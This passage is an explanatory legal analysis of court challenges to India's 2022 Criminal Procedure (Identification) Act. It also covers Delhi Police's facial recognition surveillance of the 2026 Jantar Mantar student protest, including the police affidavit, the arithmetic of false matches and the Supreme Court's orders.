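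Goel filed his petition on 19 April 2022, the day after the President's assent. Two days later the Delhi High Court issued notice, formally asking the government to respond. The petition raised many of the same objections as IFF's, but it also challenged a magistrate's power under section 5 to order measurements from anyone. Goel argued that a person who was never a suspect could be worse off than a suspect whom a court had cleared, because the deletion clause does not clearly cover people whom police never arrested. The Act's wording supports this argument, and a court could find the difference arbitrary under Article 14.

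His appeal to the Geneva Convention on prisoners of war was less persuasive, because it doesn't apply to ordinary arrests. He also feared that the Act could allow compelled psychiatric evaluation, and argued that no court would enforce Amit Shah's assurances to Parliament about what the Act excluded.

The central government's lawyer, Amit Mahajan, objected that nobody could challenge a law's validity "in vacuum", according to Udayavani's *Delhi HC seeks Centre's stand on challenge to Criminal Procedure (Identification) Act* (2022). Goel had brought public interest litigation, which lets someone sue on the public's behalf without being personally affected, and he had described no injury of his own. The Act was not yet in force, so it could not have injured anyone.

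The objection has some support in *Guruvayoor Devaswom Managing Committee v. C.K. Rajan* (2003), where the Supreme Court said that high courts should not ordinarily hear public interest litigation against the validity of a statute. It also has a practical basis, because judges with a real case before them can see how police use a power and may find a narrower way to settle the dispute.

According to The Wire (2022), Goel answered that many of the people affected lack the money or social standing to go to court. Some of his objections also need no individual facts. For example, it is clear from the text that the retention period is the same for every offence. In similar circumstances, in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down an offence of sending offensive messages online. The case was named after a student whom police had never arrested.

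The Delhi judges said the matter "requires consideration" and listed it for 15 November, according to The Hindu's *Centre's reply sought on plea against new CrPC Act* (2022).

In Chennai, V Adarsh brought a similar public interest case, and the Madras High Court issued notice on 19 September 2022, the day the Home Ministry published the Rules. Udayavani's *HC orders notice to Centre on PIL challenging criminal procedure Act* (2022) reports that he asked the court to suspend most of the Act, including section 7, while it heard the case. Section 7 protects officers from being sued for what they do in good faith. The judges gave the government six weeks to reply. There is no report that they granted the suspension, and police have continued to collect measurements.

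### The students' petition

The 2026 case largely avoids the objection that Goel faced, because its petitioners say police took data from them. Sahibe Alam and Saurabh Tripathi are students at Jamia Millia Islamia, a university in Delhi. According to Particle.news' *Delhi High Court Seeks Centre's Response to Plea Challenging Biometric Data Law*, they say police took their photographs and fingerprints in April 2025 after a peaceful campus protest. Police opened a criminal case against Tripathi, on allegations that include damage to public property, but not against Alam. Lokmat Times' *Delhi High Court issues notice on plea challenging biometric data law* (2026) reports that the students also allege officers made them sign search slips and gave them no copies. They want the court to order their data destroyed and strike down the Act.

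Alam's case is a strong example of misuse, but it may not test the Act's validity. Section 3 covers people whom police arrest, not everyone they take to a station. If police never arrested Alam and no magistrate ordered the measurements, the Act gave police no power to demand them, and the court could order their deletion without deciding whether the Act is constitutional. Tripathi's case is a better test if police did arrest him, because the Act would then probably authorise what they did.

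The Delhi High Court issued notice on 25 February 2026. Thapliyal (2026), in *Delhi High Court Seeks Centre, NCRB Response On Plea Against Law*, lists Gupta and Sekhri among the students' lawyers, and several passages she quotes match IFF's petition almost word for word. But IFF is not named as a petitioner, and no public record shows that it has filed again in its own name.

### Where the cases stand

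The Delhi High Court was due to hear the students' case on 19 March 2026, together with what Particle.news calls a similar challenge from 2022, presumably Goel's. No account of that hearing has been published. Rahim (2026), in *Writ Petition under Article 32 of the Constitution of India*, a challenge to facial recognition at a Delhi protest, describes both cases as pending before the Supreme Court.

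That is probably a drafting mistake. The press reports place both cases in the Delhi High Court, and none mentions a transfer. Rahim also cites them as ordinary writ petitions, *Goel* as 869 of 2022 and *Alam* as 672 of 2026, whereas the Supreme Court normally gives a new number to a case it transfers to itself. PRS lists challenges in the Delhi and Madras High Courts, but its note is undated, and the current status of Adarsh's case is unclear. There is no record of either court ruling on the Act's validity, so the Supreme Court still lacks the high court view it asked for in 2024.

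## Facial recognition and the 2026 Jantar Mantar protest

The 2022 Act does not mention facial recognition. In their 2022 article for The Hindu, Apar Gupta and Abhinav Sekhri warned that the word "analysis" in its definition of measurements could indirectly give legal backing to comparing stored measurements with faces from the general public. In July 2026, Delhi Police used facial recognition on the crowd at a student protest at Jantar Mantar in Delhi, and then had to defend it in the Supreme Court.

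### Which part of a match the Act covers

For a facial recognition search, police first build a reference database from photographs of known people. Software turns each photograph into a template, a string of numbers describing the face. When a camera captures a new face, the software makes a template of it and scores its similarity to each stored template. If a score reaches the threshold police have set, the system reports a match.

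The 2022 Act allows officers to photograph the people it lists and the NCRB to store and process the photographs. It gives no general power to capture anyone else's face. Section 3 does not cover passers-by, and section 5 applies only when a magistrate orders a person to give measurements for an investigation or proceeding.

Gupta and Sekhri's warning is about comparing faces. In the definition, "analysis" comes straight after "biological samples", so a court could limit it to samples such as blood and saliva. The NCRB's power to process records is a better legal basis for a face search. If police have CCTV footage of a burglary, they already hold the burglar's image as evidence, and searching stored photographs for a match looks like processing records to detect an offence. The NCRB's CrPI software reportedly allows such searches. But a power to process stored photographs does not include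 a power to collect new ones from people who are not suspected of anything, so the Act gives police much less support for using facial recognition on a crowd.

### IFF's earlier work on facial recognition

IFF was challenging police facial recognition before the 2022 Act existed. In 2019 the NCRB invited bids for a national system. *AI and Facial Recognition in India* (2020), from the Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore, describes a plan to draw images from newspapers, police intelligence, CCTV and CCTNS. IFF sent a legal notice asking what law authorised the system, and the NCRB cited a 2009 Cabinet note. A Cabinet note is an internal government document, so it would not satisfy the Puttaswamy test's requirement of a valid law. Scanning a peaceful crowd would also break an assurance from NCRB officials, quoted in the same paper, that they would not use images unless "the video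 footage is part of a crime".

Delhi Police originally acquired their own facial recognition system to trace missing children. IFF objected to "function creep", the gradual extension of a tool to purposes nobody approved. In 2022 it used India's right to information law to ask the force how the system worked. According to The Hindu's *Delhi Police's use of facial recognition technology*, police disclosed that they were matching faces against photographs taken under the 1920 Act. The 2022 Act lets police photograph many more people, so it can enlarge the database used for matching.

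Some faces in the database may not have come from arrests. In 2019 a police spokesperson said the force had added "law and order suspects" picked out from old videos of "sensitive public protest venues", according to The Free Press Journal's *Delhi Police uses facial recognition software to identify 'habitual protesters'*. This is hard to reconcile with the later claim that the system recognises only people with criminal records, unless police have since removed those images.

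In 2021, officers told The Hindu that their facial recognition software could narrow down suspects only marginally and was far from capable of real-time surveillance, but by 2026 officers were describing a live system.

### The surveillance at Jantar Mantar

The protest began around 20 June 2026. Students were angry about leaked papers in NEET, the entrance examination for medical colleges. The Cockroach Janta Party (CJP), a satirical political group, led a sit-in to demand the education minister's resignation. A. A. Rahim, the opposition MP who later challenged the surveillance, says the crowd peaked at more than 10,000. The protest became violent on 20 July, when police stopped a march on Parliament. NDTV's *Face Scan Done, Cops Now Zero In On Delhi Protesters* describes footage of people throwing stones, attacking officers and setting a vehicle on fire, and reports that police counted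 about 200 injured officers. The CJP ended the protest on 25 July after the minister resigned.

After the clashes, police installed four facial recognition units at the main entry and exit points, according to The Week (2026). *Facial recognition units deployed at CJP protest site* (Mehrotra, 2026) reports that, according to officials, high-resolution cameras captured faces in real time, including from a distance, and immediately compared them with police records. If the system recognised a wanted person, it alerted the relevant police unit. The officials also said that the system had no access to Aadhaar.

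Rahim says police also collected footage from existing CCTV cameras, drones, body-worn cameras and officers' own phones. A surveillance vehicle called Ikshana, supplied by the camera company CP Plus, processed video on site, he says, and some officers wore AjnaLens smart glasses with facial recognition. He adds that there were no signs to inform people about any of this, and that cameras near Connaught Place, a shopping district, would also have filmed people only walking past.

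He also alleges that officers took fingerprints from people at random using Abhigyan, an NCRB phone app, and checked the prints against NAFIS without arresting anyone. If that is true, police needed consent or some other legal power, because section 3 does not cover people merely for attending a protest.

The number of matches police reported rose from about 2,500 on 24 July to 2,873 for the week of 20 to 26 July. Brut's *How Delhi Police Identified 2,873 People Using Facial Recognition At CJP Protest* gives a breakdown from the police affidavit, with 2,402 matches from Crime Kundli, a biometric database run by Delhi Police, and 471 from criminal dossiers. Police linked 92 people to more than 10 cases each, and classed 47 as "history-sheeters", people with a standing police file as suspected habitual offenders.

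It is unclear how many of the matches were live. NDTV describes officers searching hundreds of gigabytes of recorded footage, whereas the early reports describe cameras checking people at the gates. The difference affects privacy because a live system could delete an unmatched face within seconds, while a later search requires police to keep footage of everyone. According to Rahim, a senior officer told The Indian Express that police were following no retention guidelines at the protest and that footage might stay on their systems indefinitely.

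### Rahim's petition

Rahim, a Communist Party of India (Marxist) member of the Rajya Sabha, filed public interest litigation in the Supreme Court on 28 July. He mainly argues that no law authorised the surveillance, so it fails the first part of the Puttaswamy test. He says the 2022 Act does not authorise it because the Act covers only listed groups, such as convicts and people under arrest, and gives police no power over a crowd. Police standing orders on protests do not mention facial recognition, and he argues that an executive order would not count as a law in any case.

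This is the best argument in the petition, although his list omits the magistrate's power under section 5 to order measurements from any person. That power is unlikely to help the police, because nobody has reported that a magistrate ordered measurements from the crowd.

His argument also exposes a gap in the 2022 Rules' exemption for people arrested only for breaching a ban on gatherings. If someone breached such a ban at Jantar Mantar, a camera could make a template of their face without any arrest, and the Rules do not restrict that.

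On proportionality, Rahim says police could have relied on barricades, entry checks, ordinary video and the riot police already at the site. He cites *Malak Singh v. State of Punjab & Haryana* (1981), in which the Supreme Court allowed discreet surveillance of habitual offenders, with safeguards. The government could also cite the judgment, because police say they were looking for known offenders. But only 47 of the 2,873 people were history-sheeters, the group closest to the one in *Malak Singh*, and the cameras had to scan everyone else to find them.

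He asks the court to stop police using facial recognition at peaceful assemblies until Parliament passes a law on it. Failing that, he wants a data protection impact assessment before each use. He also wants people who attended to be able to find out whether police matched them, see the similarity score and have their data erased. At the first hearing, his counsel, Menaka Guruswamy, added that private companies were hosting the data, according to The Pioneer's *SC agrees to hear plea on facial recognition at Jantar Mantar* (2026).

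### What the police affidavit claims

Delhi Police replied in an affidavit that the court considered on 18 August. Roy's *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests* quotes the police as saying that the system "does not automatically capture, create, generate or maintain profiles of every individual" at the site. They said they did not use it to collect personal information about any peaceful protester "unless he has a previous criminal record". They called it a proportionate way to prevent crime and protect life and property.

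The first part is a denial about profiles and may well be true, but it does not establish that the system left ordinary protesters' faces unscanned. Software can determine that someone is absent from a database only after capturing the face, making a template and comparing it. Police sources had already told Mehrotra that the cameras scanned faces in real time. The affidavit is therefore compatible with police scanning everyone and keeping a profile only of those who matched. It is not compatible with the simpler claim, which Roy also reports, that the technology captures only the faces of people already booked for offences.

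The government could reply that a scan lasting a fraction of a second is a trivial intrusion, much like a constable at the gate checking faces against photographs of wanted men. That comparison is partly persuasive if the system deletes unmatched faces at once. However, the software can search hundreds of thousands of faces, far more than the few dozen a constable can remember. Rahim argues that even momentary capture of biometric data engages the right to privacy.

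The affidavit's exception for a "previous criminal record" can also cover people who were never convicted, because police told the court that the system holds details of "accused persons facing serious offences". Civilsdaily's *Police camera 'caught' murder, rape accused at Jantar Mantar protest*, an exam-coaching site's summary of newspaper reporting, notes that the affidavit does not specify how many of the 2,873 had convictions, were awaiting trial or had merely been named in a case. Some may have been acquitted. Under the 2022 Rules, an acquitted person must usually ask for deletion, so an old photograph can easily remain on file and produce a match at a protest years later.

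Police also said that the database excludes petty offences such as traffic violations. But police sources told NDTV that 989 of the 2,873 people had serious records, including 101 with murder cases and 284 with robbery cases. The other 1,884, almost two-thirds, fall into what Civilsdaily describes as a residual category of other offences. Some of those offences may be grave, so the figures do not prove the affidavit wrong, but they do suggest that police used "serious" in two senses. Madhyamam's *Delhi Police tells SC facial recognition used only to catch 'criminals'* reports that a special investigation team would examine only those among the 2,873 with records of serious offences, which also implies that some had no such records.

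In the affidavit, police argue that the NCRB holds these people's biometrics under statutory provisions. That is probably right for photographs taken on arrest, where the 2022 Act is the obvious provision. But it justifies only the reference database, without identifying a law that let police capture the crowd's faces. Most of the matches also came from Delhi Police's own Crime Kundli, whose legal basis the police have not publicly explained. Gupta and Sekhri had expected the government to stretch the meaning of "analysis", but in published accounts of the affidavit, police instead rely on the lawful storage of old records and describe the new scans as harmless.

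Facial recognition has ordinary policing uses. The Patriot's *Facial recognition CCTV network to expand across Delhi under Safe City Project* cites police data that credit the technology with helping to solve 16 cases at one Delhi police station and 13 at another. Those results support searching for suspects after a crime, but they are weaker evidence for screening a protest, where most of the people scanned have done nothing to attract suspicion.

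### False matches

Delhi Police said in a reply dated 25 July 2022 to IFF's information request that they treated a similarity score of 80 per cent or more as a positive match. Rahim relies on that reply and calls the threshold arbitrary. Police have not published a newer figure, so it is uncertain whether they used 80 per cent in 2026.

A score of 80 per cent is a point on the software maker's own scale, not the probability that two photographs show the same person. The error rate at that score depends on the software, the cameras and the size of the database. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union tested Amazon's Rekognition at an 80 per cent setting, and the system wrongly matched 28 members of the US Congress to arrest photographs. Amazon replied that the setting was unsuitable for identifying individuals. Delhi's software is different, so its error rate could be higher or lower.

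A larger database makes false matches more likely because the system compares each new face with every stored photograph. Kava and Karunakaran, in *Delhi Police's AI surveillance network and why it's under scrutiny*, found that official accounts of the database's size range from 20,000 to about 350,000 records. If *f* is the chance of a false match in one comparison and *N* is the number of stored photographs, the chance of wrongly flagging a person who is not in the database is roughly 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

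This example uses assumed error rates. Suppose cameras scan 10,000 people once each. The database contains 200 of them, and the system correctly recognises 180 of those. The table shows what happens to the 9,800 people who are not in the database.

| Photographs in database | Assumed chance of a false match per comparison | People wrongly flagged | Wrong flags as a share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|
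| 20,000 | 1 in 100 million | 2 | 1% |
| 350,000 | 1 in 100 million | 34 | 16% |
| 20,000 | 1 in 10 million | 20 | 10% |
| 350,000 | 1 in 10 million | 337 | 65% |

With the larger database, a system that errs once in ten million comparisons would be wrong about most of the people it flagged. The example is simplified. A larger database would probably contain more of the crowd, which would add correct matches, but scanning the same people repeatedly over a week would add false ones. Bad light, masks and awkward camera angles would also make errors more likely.

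There is some direct evidence of errors at Jantar Mantar. *Delhi Police Facial Recognition Flaw* (Sankpal, 2026) reports that The Indian Express checked police, jail and court records. According to Civilsdaily, the newspaper examined 205 of the people flagged, all of them accused of murder, attempted murder, rape or sexual offences against children. At least 25 were in Delhi prisons when the system placed them at the protest, 21 of them on 25 July alone.

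That is 12 per cent of the sample. The true error rate among the 205 could be higher, because the check could not detect a false match with someone who was free but at home. Applying 12 per cent to all 2,873 would be a mistake, because people accused of murder and rape are more likely than most to be in jail, so this method would find a lower error rate among the rest.

Police respond that a match is only a first step. According to Brut, they promise in the affidavit that officers will verify in the field that a person was present before taking any action. Proper verification would clear a prisoner quickly, since the jail has a record, but it would be harder to clear someone who was at home alone that afternoon. Civilsdaily notes that police have set no public standard or deadline for these checks and do not tell people that the system has flagged them.

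### The Supreme Court since August

The Supreme Court of India (2026) was already hearing petitions about violence at the protests when Rahim filed his. On 13 August it joined his case to the others and issued notice to the central government and the Delhi Police commissioner, according to Hindustan Times' *SC to test legality of Delhi Police use of facial recognition* (2026). On 18 August it considered the affidavit and said it would set up a committee to examine alleged police excesses.

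On 1 September the court used its special powers under Article 142 of the Constitution to quash the criminal cases against student protesters across India. It also barred new cases over the events of 20 to 25 July, except that Delhi Police may register a single first information report against the 2,873 (Telangana Today, 2026). LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Quashes FIRs Across Country Over Student Protests* describes them as people who were present and had serious criminal antecedents, while The Leaflet's *Supreme Court Quashes FIRs Against Jantar Mantar Protesters* describes them as accused of violence or property damage. The second description goes beyond the police figures, because a match with an old record is not evidence of violence or property damage at the protest.

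The exception is hard to reconcile with the affidavit, in which police told the court that a match proves little until officers verify it. The order singles out everyone on a list of matches, though verification was still pending. The Indian Express published its findings three days later. The order permits an investigation and does not find anyone guilty, so police remain free to stop investigating the people who were in jail.

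If police arrest someone because of a false match, the 2022 Act lets them take that person's measurements and add them to the NCRB's records. Someone acquitted in an older case but named in the new one could also be unable to have the older record deleted while the new case is pending.

There is no report that the court has ruled on whether the facial recognition was legal. A separate case about police filming of the protest went to the Delhi High Court, where police denied any illegal snooping, according to Mehrotra. IFF is not the petitioner in Rahim's case, and his petition does not list Gupta or Sekhri among its lawyers. IFF's clearest contribution is the 2022 reply on the 80 per cent threshold. In The Reporters' Collective's *Banned in Europe, Scanning Faces in India*, Gupta commented on India's lack of legal limits on live facial recognition, though not in connection with this protest.

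Delhi Police have continued to expand their equipment while the case is pending. In October, *Delhi police riot vans, facial recognition cameras raise surveillance questions* (McConvey, 2026) reported plans for AI-equipped riot vans and a network of facial recognition cameras.
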